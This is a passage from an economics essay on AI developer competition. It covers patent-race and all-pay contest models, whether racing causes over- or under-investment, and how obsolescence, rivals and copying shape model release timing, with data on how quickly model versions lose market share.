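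*Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) connects Loury's model with a simpler kind of contest. If the hazard is proportional to spending and firms are very patient, each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. The example in which Alder and Birch chose between budgets of $10 billion and $20 billion used this rule.

### When one firm pulls ahead

Neither Loury's race nor Lee and Wilde's really has a leader, because a firm that has spent heavily for a year without success is no closer to the prize than one that started today. Grossman and Shapiro add progress by requiring each firm to complete two stages of equal difficulty, and each firm sees when its rival completes the first.

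To solve this kind of race, start at the end and work backwards. If both firms have completed the first stage, they are in the basic race above, so each spends $11.3 billion a year and has a place worth $3.3 billion. That value tells the laggard what it would gain by catching up, and tells the leader what it would lose. With the same prize, discount rate and cost of speed at both stages, spending is:

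| State of the race | Yearly spending |
|---|---|
| **Neither firm has finished the first stage** | $3.2 billion each |
| **Alder has finished it and Birch has not** | Alder $4.0 billion, Birch $1.6 billion |
| **Both have finished it** | $11.3 billion each |

When Alder pulls ahead, it spends more because it is closer to the prize. Birch spends less because finishing the first stage would now only bring it level. If Birch catches up, both firms spend far more than before. Grossman and Shapiro prove that the leader always spends more than the laggard and that both increase their spending when the laggard draws level. When one firm first takes the lead, either firm could in theory spend more or less, but in their simulations with an ordinary cost function, the firm that fell behind never increased its spending.

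A company that falls behind may also quit. Suppose each company must pay a fixed amount each year to stay in the race, perhaps for a minimum team and data centre, on top of what it spends on speed. In the example, Birch stays in after falling behind if the fixed cost is $2 billion a year, but quits if it is $2.1 billion. Alder then has no rival left to beat. Grossman and Shapiro find that quitting is most likely when fixed costs are high, the prize is small or firms discount the future heavily.

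The expensive final stage also affects whether the leader should share its results. If Alder sold Birch its first-stage discovery, the firms' joint value would fall from $6.7 billion to $6.5 billion, because they would go straight into the most expensive part of the race. No fee could therefore make both better off. Cooperating on the first stage from the beginning would help, however, even though the firms would still race in the second. If they agreed on their first-stage budgets and shared the result, their joint value at the start would be $5.5 billion instead of $4.8 billion.

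### How small a lead can end a race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that even a tiny lead can decide a patent race. In its simplest model, a firm's chance of success rises with its experience, all firms learn at the same speed, and a firm that stops cannot return. The race would be profitable for one firm alone but not for two that both stayed until the end.

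Suppose Alder starts a day before Birch. If both continue, Alder will be the first to have enough experience to make a profit even with Birch still in the race. From then on Alder will never quit, and Birch will have to, because it would lose money by continuing. Birch can foresee this on its first day, so it should quit immediately and save its money. Birch might win by luck if it stayed, but staying is worthwhile only if it has a chance of becoming the favourite.

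A laggard has a chance of winning if it can overtake the leader, which is called leapfrogging. This can happen when research has several stages and who completes each one first depends on luck. A firm with less experience may complete the first stage before its rival and immediately become the favourite. Depending on the costs and the prize, the laggard may quit at the start, stay for a limited time, or continue until its rival completes the first stage.

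Leapfrogging can also happen when firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay. Suppose Alder is one step from the finish and Birch is two steps away. In each period a firm can take one step for $1 billion or two steps for $3 billion. The prize is $10 billion. If both reach the finish in the same period, the firm that has taken more steps in total wins, and if their totals are equal, they split the prize.

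If Alder always took one step, Birch would take two and earn half the prize, for a gain of $2 billion. If Alder always took two, Birch would have no hope and would quit, but then Alder would be wasting money on the extra step. In equilibrium, both companies therefore choose at random. Alder takes one step with a probability of 60 percent and two otherwise, while Birch quits with a probability of 60 percent and takes two steps otherwise. Birch's expected profit is zero whether it quits or takes two steps.

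If Birch is two steps behind instead, it always quits, because it can't catch up before Alder sees what it has done. Fudenberg and colleagues find more generally that firms that are level compete hard, a firm one step behind sometimes continues, and a firm two steps behind gives up. As the delay in observing rivals approaches zero, even the smallest lead becomes decisive again.

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, combine chance with continuous competition. One of their models is a tug-of-war, in which each success moves the race towards one firm's finish line and away from the other's. *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (2022) describes it as a series of races like Lee and Wilde's, in which each firm chooses its effort anew each turn. In their main model, Harris and Vickers find that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap narrows.

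People seem to behave roughly like this in the laboratory. Kassab and Xie (2025) paired players at random in patent races and let them see each other's positions. Average effort was highest when players were level, lower for leaders and lowest for followers. Players moved closer to the theoretical equilibrium in the second half of the sessions, so some probably had to learn it.

Several features of frontier AI should keep laggards in the race. Developers can't see all of each other's internal research, and luck plays some part in which techniques work. Leads also shrink quickly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates that when a new release puts a developer ahead of the other leading companies, its capability lead shrinks by 40 to 50 percent over a year. A developer slightly behind can therefore expect to get close again, which makes a long and expensive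 race more likely than laggards giving up early.

But a better rival can also discourage spending. That paper assumes that customers choose among competing AI models, so a given improvement wins a developer fewer customers when a rival is strong. This lowers the value of further improvement for any model with less than 68 percent of the market, and no model in the data has that much. The patent-race result depends on success ending the competition, whereas in this market a developer that improves its model still has to share customers with its rivals.

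### The all-pay contest for AGI

A team that falls behind in these races can quit and stop spending. Naudé and Dimitri instead model the race for AGI as an all-pay contest, where losers also pay in full. Because AGI is so hard to build, they expect few teams to compete.

A textbook all-pay contest shows why weaker teams stay out. Suppose the team that spends most always wins, and three teams value the prize at $10 billion, $8 billion and $6 billion. These values can differ because of skill as well as ambition, since a team that does research more cheaply can afford to compete harder for the same prize.

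No team wants its spending to be predictable. If one were certain to spend $5 billion, a rival could beat it by spending slightly more. In equilibrium, the strongest team picks an amount at random between zero and $8 billion. The second team stays out with a probability of 20 percent and otherwise picks at random from the same range. If the third team spent $6 billion, it would have a 75 percent chance of beating the strongest team, an 80 percent chance of beating the second, and a 60 percent chance of beating both. It would therefore pay $6 billion for an expected prize of $3.6 billion. It would lose money at every other level of spending too, so it stays out.

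The strongest team expects a profit of $2 billion and the second team expects none. Together they spend $7.2 billion on average. If both valued the prize at $10 billion, they would spend a combined $10 billion on average and neither would expect a profit. So even two teams, if evenly matched, can spend as much on average as the prize is worth.

Naudé and Dimitri also consider an intermediate prize, a reward for a result short of full AGI. This prize makes a team more likely to find the dominant AGI application, so Naudé and Dimitri think public control becomes more urgent. They recommend taxing AI and using public procurement to reduce the teams' payoffs and increase the research needed to compete.

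The model's prediction of a small field looks right so far, but this is weak support for it, because the cost of compute alone would keep most companies out. Real developers also receive intermediate prizes all the time by selling models that fall short of AGI. These sales can keep a company in the race when its chance of finishing first would not justify the cost. The textbook rule that the biggest spender always wins is too strict for AI, since a developer that is ahead can still lose.

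### Do races lead to too much spending?

The traditional view is that competing firms spend too much on research if the winner's prize equals the full benefit to society. Loury found that each firm overspends in this case because firms duplicate each other's work, and that too many firms enter. *Distributional Competition* (2026) explains that each firm values winning the whole prize, while a social planner cares only about how much sooner the discovery arrives than it would have with the other firms' research alone.

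But a developer also ignores what customers gain beyond the price they pay. Grossman and Shapiro note that large benefits to consumers strengthen the case for policies that increase research. The question is therefore whether business stealing is larger than this gain to customers.

In the basic race, business stealing is by far the larger effect. Racing costs $2.7 billion more than cooperation and adds only 5.6 percent to the discovery's value today. Society is better off with the race only if the discovery is worth more than $48 billion in total, including the winner's $10 billion. A planner who could set both budgets would choose the racing level only if the discovery were worth about $233 billion, which would require customers to gain more than 20 times as much as the winner.

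These figures come from a race for a single discovery that someone would make within months anyway. If customers keep buying better models, the competition doesn't end with one discovery, and each improvement gives them something new. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, by Zhang, Zhang and Xu, studies this kind of competition using sales on a marketplace where application builders can easily switch between models. It estimates that business stealing is 74 percent of the benefit customers receive and don't pay for, which implies that developers invest too little.

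Their ratio comes from market shares. A typical leading developer has 27 percent of the market, its main rivals have 54 percent, and other options, such as free models and small unranked ones, have 19 percent. In their model, an improvement draws customers from each alternative in proportion to its share, so 54 of every 73 customers the developer gains come from its main rivals. The profit those rivals lose offsets some of the customers' gain, while the other 19 customers switch without any loss to a major developer. The ratio is therefore 54 divided by 73, or 74 percent.

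The assumptions therefore determine much of the result. With this kind of demand, and with prices set to maximise profit given rivals' prices, the ratio is below one whenever customers have any outside option, and the data determine only how far below. Zhang, Zhang and Xu relax the pricing assumption by using a range of profit margins and estimates of how strongly customers respond to price, and get ratios between 15 and 89 percent. All of these ratios imply too little investment, but they all rely on the same model of how customers choose.

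The main calculation also holds rivals' investment plans fixed, so it leaves out the escalation that is central to a patent race. In a separate simulation of how often firms release models, the authors let rivals respond and still find that a planner would want more frequent releases than competing firms provide. This gives some support to the direction of the result, but the simulation has a stable outcome only for some release costs.

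The model also leaves out knowledge spillovers, where one developer's research helps others improve. Including them would strengthen the case that developers invest too little. A final prize such as AGI, which the model also lacks, would strengthen the case that they invest too much. Finally, the model omits people who neither build nor buy AI models, including workers whose wages might fall and patients who might benefit from new medicines.

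The most important omission is safety. The planner in this comparison adds up profits, customers' gains and the cost of compute, but does not count harm from accidents, misuse or loss of control. On the main estimate, a small improvement in capability is worth only 17 percent more to society than to the developer, so an improvement worth $100 million to the developer is worth $117 million to society before counting any harm. If the expected harm to others exceeded $17 million, the developer would be investing too much rather than too little. An improvement that raised the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 50,000 would cause $20 million of expected harm.

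Nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so the market data can't settle whether developers spend too much overall. The estimate still casts doubt on the common assumption that competition for customers alone must lead to excessive spending. The argument that developers overspend on AI is much stronger if it rests on a winner-takes-all prize or on danger to others. Gan points out that each developer bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates. The answer may also differ between kinds of research, since a company could easily spend too much on making models more capable and too little on making them safe.

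## What a developer gains and loses by waiting to release

A developer with a working model can start selling it or keep improving it. Another month of work makes the model more attractive to customers but postpones revenue and gives other companies time to catch up. This trade-off is easiest to see for one firm that takes its rivals' progress as given.

### When one firm should release

Suppose Alder's model would earn $100 million over its lifetime if it went on sale today. One more month of work would raise this to $103 million, but a month's delay makes future profit worth 1 percent less, so waiting a month would gain Alder about $2 million. As the easy improvements run out, a further month might add only half a percent, and waiting would lose money. Alder should release when the percentage gain from another month of work falls to the 1 percent lost by waiting.

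Qi derives this rule before turning to a game between two firms. In the numerical example, a firm that releases a model of quality *q*(*t*) at time *t* earns a profit, in today's money, of

e^(−*rt*) × *q*(*t*),

where *r* is the discount rate. This is highest when quality is growing at exactly the rate *r*. Quality follows the curve *q*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−γ*t*), which starts at zero and approaches 1, a perfect model, at a speed set by γ. It grows at the rate γ / (e^(γ*t*) − 1). Setting this equal to *r* and solving for *t* gives the best release date:

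*t* = (1/γ) × ln((γ + *r*) / *r*).

If γ is 1 and *r* is 0.1 a year, the answer is ln 11, or 2.4 years. The table shows what happens at other dates.

| Release after | Quality | Growth of quality per year | Profit in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| **6 months** | 0.39 | 154% | 0.374 |
| **1 year** | 0.63 | 58% | 0.572 |
| **2 years** | 0.86 | 16% | 0.708 |
| **2.4 years** | 0.91 | 10% | 0.715 |
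| **3 years** | 0.95 | 5% | 0.704 |

A firm that releases five months too early loses only about 1 percent of its profit, so a modest extra cost of delay can make the best release date much earlier. A faster developer releases a better model sooner. If γ doubles, the best release date is at 1.5 years and quality at release is 0.95.

Qi doesn't estimate γ from data, so 2.4 years isn't a forecast. The 10 percent discount rate is also far too low to reflect what an AI developer loses by waiting, because it accounts only for receiving the money later and not for rivals' models improving in the meantime.

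### How quickly models lose market share

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* measures this obsolescence with data from OpenRouter, the AI model marketplace that also supplied the data for its estimate of business stealing. Zhang, Zhang and Xu reconstructed weekly sales of 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. They estimated each version's revenue from its posted price and the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that it processed. A version's trained weights never change, so any loss of market share comes from changes outside the model.

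Their main sample is 62 frontier versions, which ranked in the top 10 percent for capability at release. Customers take a few weeks to adopt a new model, so the authors measured each version's decline from its fourth week. The median frontier version lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue in the next 12 weeks. It had lost three quarters after 20 weeks and 96 percent after a year.

OpenAI's GPT-4o followed the usual pattern. Its share of revenue rose to 18 percent after its launch in May 2024, then fell in steps as rivals released new models, and was below 1 percent a year after launch. Developers typically announce a version's retirement 11 months after release, and by then it has earned 88 percent of its lifetime revenue on the marketplace.

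Price cuts by competitors explain almost none of this, because developers rarely change the price of a model already on sale. The main cause is that customers are very sensitive to capability. Zhang, Zhang and Xu estimate that an advantage of one standard deviation, measured across all the models on sale, multiplies a version's share by about 15. The best available model improves by about one standard deviation a year. In their demand model, an unchanged version therefore loses share at a yearly rate of

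sensitivity to capability × (1 − own share) × pace of improvement = 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03 ≈ 2.8.

The version loses share at a continuous rate of 2.8 per year, so after a year it keeps e^(−2.8), or 6 percent, of its share. A separate calculation that uses neither the sensitivity nor the pace of improvement gives a rate of about 2.6.

That second calculation, which covers the 28 frontier versions still on sale a year after launch, also shows who gained the share they lost. Rivals' newer versions took 84 percent of it, and newer versions from the same developer took 14 percent. Separating the two requires assuming that the appeal of some versions stayed constant, and the calculation uses those at least 26 weeks old whose prices hadn't changed. Age cut-offs from 12 to 45 weeks put the rivals' part between 76 and 90 percent, but a one-year cut-off lowers it to about half. The one-year cut-off leaves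 no versions to compare with in the first year of the data, so the shorter ones are more credible.

The speed of the decline depends on what customers use the model for. The next table shows how long a frontier version takes to lose half its share of the tokens in each use.

| Use | Share of all classified tokens | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|
| **Programming** | 51% | 9 weeks |
| **Technology** | 22% | 14 weeks |
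| **Science** | 10% | 15 weeks |
| **Role-play** | 10% | 29 weeks |
| **Finance** | 2.5% | 19 weeks |
| **Legal** | 1% | 22 weeks |
| **Translation** | 1% | No measurable decline |

Programmers gain a lot from a slightly better model, because a coding agent that makes fewer mistakes can finish more of its work. Translators seem to gain less, though the translation figure is misleading because customers keep adopting a model for translation during most of its first year, which hides any later decline. Still, a developer whose customers are mostly programmers has much more to lose from a few months' delay than one that sells to translators or lawyers.

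### From market share to revenue

A version's revenue can hold steady even as its market share falls. If its share drops from 20 percent to 2 percent while the market grows tenfold, it earns as much as before. Something close to this happened on OpenRouter, where spending grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. Among versions still on sale after a year, the median version was earning only 8 percent less than in its fourth week.

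Most developers can't count on such growth. Zhang, Zhang and Xu put OpenAI's total revenue growth at about threefold a year and Anthropic's at about 4.5-fold. If the market grew that fast, a frontier version's revenue would fall by 67 to 78 percent in its first year, a continuous rate of decline of 1.1 to 1.5. Anthropic's revenue grew faster than this in 2026, but some of that growth probably came from customers who left its rivals, so it overstates market growth.

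OpenRouter's customers are also unusual in that they are mostly application builders who can switch models easily. They don't include large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly because they have to test a new model on their own work first. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) suggests that such testing may be why older open-weight models, which anyone can download, remain in use beside newer ones, but it doesn't follow customers over time, so it can't confirm this.

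The developers' own consumer products are missing too. When a company makes a new model the default in its chatbot, use of the old one falls sharply right away. But subscribers pay for the chatbot, not for a particular model, so subscriptions may protect a developer's revenue even when its models become obsolete quickly.

The marketplace has also shifted towards cheaper models. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models from the four leading US developers made up 23 percent of OpenRouter's traffic by July 2026. In mid-2025, closed models from all developers had made up roughly 80 percent. The leading developers charge more, so their share of spending is higher than their share of traffic. Even so, the data reflect customers who can leave easily better than they reflect these companies' whole businesses.

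### The release date with obsolescence

A model becomes obsolete as rivals improve, whether or not it is on sale. If Alder finishes a model and waits a year to release it, the model will face much stronger competition at launch. The rate of obsolescence therefore adds to the discount rate as a cost of delay.

If obsolescence is 1.3 a year, the middle of the range for dollar revenue, and quality still follows Qi's curve, the cost of delay rises from 0.1 to 1.4 a year and the best release date becomes ln(2.4/1.4) = 0.54 years. Alder should then release after about six and a half months instead of 2.4 years, with a quality of 0.42 instead of 0.91. The discount rate now hardly matters. At Gan's rate of about 3 percent, the best date is only about a week later.

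This example combines a measured loss with an invented quality curve, so the direction and rough size of the change mean more than the exact date. The date also depends on how much share a version loses to its developer's own later models. The rate of 1.3 includes that loss, which isn't a reason to hurry because the developer decides when those models appear. Removing the 14 percent that went to the developer's own newer versions lowers the rate to about 1.0 and moves the best date to about eight months. When Zhang, Zhang and Xu allow customers to switch more readily between models from the same developer, the 14 percent rises to 36 percent. Removing that lowers the rate to about 0.4 and moves the best date to about 13 months.

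The demand estimates also give a rule that doesn't need Qi's curve. If delay costs 1.4 a year, waiting is worthwhile only if the extra work raises the model's revenue at least that fast. With a sensitivity of 2.74, the model must improve by 1.4/2.74, or about half a standard deviation, a year, which is half the pace of the frontier. So Alder should keep working on a model while it is improving at least half as fast as the best models on the market, then release it and move on to the next one.

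### Older models and the cost of each release

Qi's firm has nothing on sale before its release, but a real developer usually has an older model on the market. Some customers of the new model would otherwise have paid for the old one. Economists call this the replacement effect, and it favours waiting.

Suppose Alder already sells a model with a quality of 0.2 on Qi's scale, and the new model will replace it completely. Alder then gains only the difference in quality, *q*(*t*) − 0.2. This difference is small early on, so each improvement raises it by a large percentage. If delay costs 1.4 a year, the best release date moves later, from six and a half months to about nine.

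It isn't clear how strong this effect is in practice. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that new models in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet family mainly took customers from older Sonnets and had little effect on demand for other companies' models. By contrast, Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 attracted many users without an immediate fall in demand for other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an extreme case in Zhang, Zhang and Xu's data, had more than 80 percent of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

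These findings seem to conflict with the conclusion that rivals take most of a version's lost share. The results differ partly because Demirer and colleagues looked at what happened around individual releases, while the other study added up a year of losses. Rivals released comparable models more than once every two weeks, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one release. The part of the lost share that goes to the developer's own versions could well be closer to 36 percent than to 14 percent, especially for a developer with loyal customers.

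Each release also costs money, because the developer has to evaluate the model, do safety work and prepare its servers, so it has a reason to save up improvements and release them together. Suppose each month of Alder's research would add $10 million a month to profit once it reached customers, and each release costs $45 million. If Alder releases every *n* months, it has on average *n*/2 months of unreleased work, which costs it 5*n* million dollars a month in lost profit. The releases themselves cost 45/*n* million dollars a month. The total is lowest when Alder releases every three months, with lost profit and release costs each at $15 million a month. If a release cost four times as much, Alder should release every six months.

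Zhang, Zhang and Xu prove a similar result for a model of the market in which a tiny improvement attracts few customers, a larger one attracts many, and beyond some point there are few left to win. A firm should therefore wait until its unreleased improvement reaches a certain size, which is larger when a release costs more.

A version's development cost is harder to recover than its release cost because its best months pass quickly. If the market grows three- to fourfold a year and 60 percent of revenue is left after the cost of serving customers, a version must reach annualised revenue of 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost within about a month of launch to recover that cost. A version that cost $500 million to develop would need annualised revenue of roughly $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion. Developers can survive on less revenue per version because they build several versions from the same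 underlying model and reuse much of what they learn.

### Releasing now and fixing later

Qi's formula assumes that a model stops improving when it goes on sale. Software companies usually keep repairing their products after launch, so they lose less by releasing early. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a company that can release a product with bugs and then send customers a patch. Writing a patch costs the same for a thousand customers as for a million, so a company with a bigger market has more reason to release early and repair later.

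Suppose launching early brings in an extra $2 per customer, but fixing the bugs after launch costs $5 million more than fixing them before. With one million customers, the company gains $2 million and loses $5 million, so it should wait. With ten million customers, it gains $20 million and still loses only $5 million, so it should launch early. A carmaker that gains the same $2 per customer but has to repair each car separately, at $3 per car, loses money by launching early no matter how many cars it sells.

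In this model, a software monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than is best for society. A plausible reason is that customers benefit from getting the product sooner, but the company collects only part of that benefit. In a 2003 version of the paper that adds a competitor, the firm whose product customers value more launches earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs, and then spends more on patches.

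Users can also help to find the faults. *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013) models a company that stops testing at launch and relies on reports from its users. A larger user base finds bugs faster, but each unfixed bug annoys more people and loses the company more goodwill. Better reporting doesn't always favour an earlier launch. If users find bugs quickly, for instance, a company may be able to test for longer beforehand and still have time to fix the rest.

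AI developers can easily patch a model that runs on their own servers, because an update reaches every customer at once. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) divides updates into patches, such as small retraining runs and changes in price or speed, and pivots, which switch to a new underlying model. Patches are cheap and easy to reverse compared with pivots. In Buhai's theory, developers alternate between quiet periods, patches and occasional pivots. As with other real options, waiting is worth less when a decision is easy to reverse, so a developer can release sooner if it expects only faults that a patch can fix.

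### Harm that an update cannot repair

A patch prevents further harm, but it doesn't undo the harm if someone has already used the model to steal data or carry out an attack. A developer that has published a model's weights can't even withdraw the model, because other people have copies.

Suppose Alder would earn an extra $200 million by releasing a month early. There is a 5 percent chance that the model has a serious flaw, which another month of testing would catch. If Alder could repair the flaw after launch for $500 million, including compensation, the expected cost is $25 million, so it should release early. If the flaw would instead cause $10 billion of permanent damage, the expected cost is $500 million, so it would be better to wait. But if Alder would pay for only a fifth of that damage, its own expected cost is $100 million, so it would still release early.

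Qi's example includes this kind of harm, which falls on society and shrinks as quality improves. With the original discount rate of 10 percent, a planner who counts the harm waits 2.64 years, about three months longer than the single firm. So Qi's firm releases too early even without a rival, while the software monopolist in *Sell First, Fix Later* releases too late. The two models count different things. Bugs make a product less valuable to its buyers, so a software company already has a reason to fix them. Harm to people who aren't customers gives the company no such reason unless they can sue or regulators step in. However, Qi leaves out the benefit customers get beyond what they pay, which is a reason to release sooner.

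Qi also assumes that more development always makes a model safer and that a perfect model does no harm. These assumptions are reasonable for errors and accidents, but a more capable model may be more useful to criminals. If a model has cyber skills like Claude Mythos Preview's, another six months of capability work could make it more dangerous. Waiting would reduce the harm only if the developer used the time for safety work or potential victims used it to prepare, perhaps with the help of a limited release.

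The value of waiting also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) examines how long withholding an open-weight model delays each group of potential users. If attackers can find a substitute within a month, withholding the model for a year delays them by only a month, but it may deny defenders a useful tool for the whole year.

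## How rivals change the release date

Without rivals, the firm in Qi's example releases after 2.4 years, or sooner if its model is becoming obsolete. A rival gives it another reason to hurry if the first firm to release takes the larger share of the market. How much earlier it releases depends on how large that advantage is and how long it lasts. In some markets the second firm to release does better, so each firm waits for the other.

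### The preemption game

In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985), waiting makes a new technology cheaper to adopt, but the first firm to adopt it earns extra profit until its rival follows. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, explains how to solve the two-firm game by working backwards. Once one firm has adopted, the other has no one left to preempt, so it picks the date that gives it the highest payoff. Each firm can then compare this payoff from following with the payoff from leading at every possible date.

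Qi replaces the falling cost with rising quality. Suppose the first firm to release permanently gets 60 percent of the market and the second gets 40 percent. As before, γ is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1, so a firm with the whole market would earn the most, 0.715, by releasing after 2.4 years. The second firm releases at that date and earns 40 percent of 0.715, or 0.286, however early the first firm releases.

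| First release after | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| **3 months** | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| **6 months** | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| **8.6 months** | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| **1 year** | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| **2.4 years** | 0.43 | 0.29 |

Alder would most like to lead at 2.4 years and earn 0.43. But if Birch expects this, it will release a day earlier and earn 0.43 itself. Alder can foresee that too, so it plans to release a day before Birch, and so on. The first release keeps moving forward as long as leading pays more than following. It stops at the date *t* where the two are equal:

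0.6 × e^(−0.1*t*) × (1 − e^(−*t*)) = 0.4 × 0.715.

The first release comes at 0.72 years, or 8.6 months. Before then, the model is so poor that each firm would rather let the other release first. Quality at the first release is 0.51, compared with 0.91 for a firm without a rival. Both firms also earn less than the 0.358 each would earn if they could agree to release together at 2.4 years.

A larger first-mover advantage leaves both firms worse off, because they race harder for it:

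| First firm's market share | First release after | Quality at first release | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **55%** | 1.05 years | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| **60%** | 0.72 years | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| **70%** | 0.38 years | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The race depends on firms being free to change their plans. In an earlier model by Jennifer Reinganum, which Hoppe describes, firms commit to their dates in advance and the leader keeps its higher profit. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that both firms can adopt late and at the same time if a firm would gain little enough by moving first, as when its rival would follow at once. Late joint adoption can't happen under Qi's rule, because the first firm keeps 60 percent of the market even if its rival follows the next day.

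### Why the second firm should wait

Qi's equation for the first release date assumes that the second firm waits, so it fits an outcome in which one firm releases at 0.72 years and the other at 2.4 years, with chance deciding which goes first. Qi instead states that both firms release at 0.72 years. They would then split the market and earn 0.238 each, but either could earn 0.286 by waiting until 2.4 years.

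Qi treats clusters of AI releases as evidence for the model, but the two-firm example implies a gap of 20 months between releases. The gap is much shorter if AI models become obsolete quickly. With the delay cost of 1.4 a year from the obsolescence example, the first firm releases after about two months and the second after six and a half.

Extra rivals can also bring releases closer together. Suppose the first of three firms to release gets 45 percent of the market, the second 35 percent and the third 20 percent. With the original discount rate, the last firm still waits 2.4 years. The other two release after 0.40 and 0.57 years, only two months apart, because no firm wants to come third.

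Qi finds that more firms always make the first release earlier, but this holds only for some divisions of the market. If a third firm joins and the leader still gets 60 percent, with 20 percent for each follower, the first release moves from 0.72 years to 0.28. If the leader's share drops to 40 percent instead, with 30 percent for each follower, the first release moves later, to 0.88 years, because the newcomer makes leading less profitable as well as following.

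A developer that is clearly ahead has less need to rush. Suppose Alder's model improves twice as fast as Birch's and the split is again 60 to 40. Alder would be willing to release first from 0.42 years onward, but Birch wouldn't be until 0.72 years. Alder can therefore wait until just before 0.72 years, when its model's quality is 0.76. If Birch's model improved as fast as Alder's, the first release would come at 0.42 years, with a quality of 0.57.

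Qi concludes instead that the faster firm races harder. I think this is a mistake, because Qi's formula compares the faster firm's profit from leading with the slower firm's profit from following, whereas each firm should compare its own two options.

In practice, Alder may not know how fast Birch is. Hoppe reports Kenneth Hendricks's result that uncertainty about a rival's ability to innovate delays the first adoption and lets firms keep some of the first-mover advantage.

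### When it pays to go second

The first firm to try something new also shows its rivals whether it works. Suppose launching a new kind of AI product costs $2 billion. If it succeeds, the first firm earns $6 billion before that cost and the second earns $4 billion. If it fails, neither firm earns anything. The second firm launches only if the first one succeeds, so it never pays for a failure.

Each firm prefers to lead when the chance of success is above 50 percent and to follow when it is below. At 60 percent, leading is worth $1.6 billion on average and following is worth $1.2 billion. At 40 percent, leading is still profitable, at $0.4 billion on average, but following is worth $0.8 billion, so each firm would rather wait and see whether the other succeeds.

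Hoppe analysed a fuller version of this game and found that a slightly lower chance of success can make both firms better off. When the chance is just above a threshold, the firms race until leading is worth no more than following. If it falls just below the threshold, they no longer race, so they avoid the waste that racing causes.

Copying also helps the second firm. Once a model is on sale, rivals can study what it does well and train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. If copying in Qi's example leaves the first firm with 45 percent of the market and gives the second 55 percent, the first firm can earn at most 0.322, while the second earns 0.393 by releasing immediately afterwards.

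Now neither firm wants to go first, and both wait longer than 2.4 years. If they choose their dates at random in the same way, there is a 50% chance that neither has released by 3.9 years. Each expects to earn 0.322, more than the 0.286 it would earn in the race. But when models become obsolete quickly, firms lose too much by waiting to hold back for long. With a delay cost of 1.4 a year, the same advantage moves the typical first release only from 6.5 months to about 9.5 months.

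A firm that is behind can also deliberately weaken the leader's advantage. Qi suggests this is why Meta published the weights of its Llama models while it trailed OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta gave up direct revenue from the models, but it has other businesses that benefit if AI becomes cheap and interchangeable. Qi argues that the leader hurries to sell its model before the free one arrives. But once the free model is available, being first is worth less, so firms have less reason to race.

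The second firm may also have a better product. *Better Late Than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) models a market in which quality improves with time and each firm can enter once. In one kind of equilibrium, one firm enters early with a basic product and has the market to itself for a while. Its rival keeps developing, enters later with a better product, and earns more over its lifetime. In the paper's example, this happens if customers differ enough in how much they value quality.

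Later work suggests that varied customers are not enough to give the second firm an advantage. According to Hoppe, firms in this kind of market always race to be first if quality improves at no cost, and the second firm gains an advantage only if development is expensive enough. *Innovation timing games* (Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube, 2005) likewise finds a waiting game for new products when research costs are high, and for new production processes at any level of research costs. AI development is very expensive, which seems to favour waiting. But in the version Hoppe describes, a firm stops paying for development once it enters the market, whereas an AI developer immediately starts paying for the next model.

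Uncertain returns can also slow both firms down. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) models two firms that can invest in competing research projects. In one equilibrium, the threat of preemption reduces the option value of waiting, and one firm invests before the other. In another, both firms invest later than a single firm would, because each expects that its own investment would start a race. A developer that has finished a risky kind of product might delay release for the same reason, as long as it can trust its rival to wait too.

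Evidence from older industries is mixed. Hoppe cites David Genesove's study of US daily newspapers, which found that a newspaper was less likely to adopt offset presses if its only local competitor had closed, as preemption predicts. But Golder and Tellis found in a study of 50 product markets that later entrants did better on average and that almost half of the pioneers failed. Earlier studies had made pioneers look more successful by leaving out the ones that failed.

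### How long a lead lasts in AI

In Qi's example, the first firm keeps 60 percent of the market forever, even after its rival releases a much better model. The OpenRouter data don't support this for individual models, because customers soon switch to newer ones. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* also tracks 277 applications that use the marketplace. A new frontier version typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of arriving, and its share within the application peaked after about four weeks.

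A developer's technical lead lasts longer than any one model's sales. Zhang, Zhang and Xu looked at 47 occasions when a release improved a developer's position relative to the average of the five leading developers by at least 0.15 standard deviations of capability. The average lead was 0.51 standard deviations in the month of the release, 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. Over that year, the lead shrank from about six months of progress at the frontier to about two and a half. The exact speed of the decline is uncertain, and the paper's other versions of the calculation give a slower one.

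Developers of open-weight models have also been catching up. Between early 2024 and May 2026, the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations, or from about nine months of progress to four and a half. The narrower gap doesn't show how much of the progress came from copying, because open-weight developers also do their own research.

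Revenue may last longer than the technical lead. The extra revenue developers earn after these 47 releases shows no measurable decline within a year, although the estimate is imprecise. Customers who come for one model may stay for the next. So being first could still be valuable, but a developer has to keep releasing good models to benefit from it.

### A game of repeated releases

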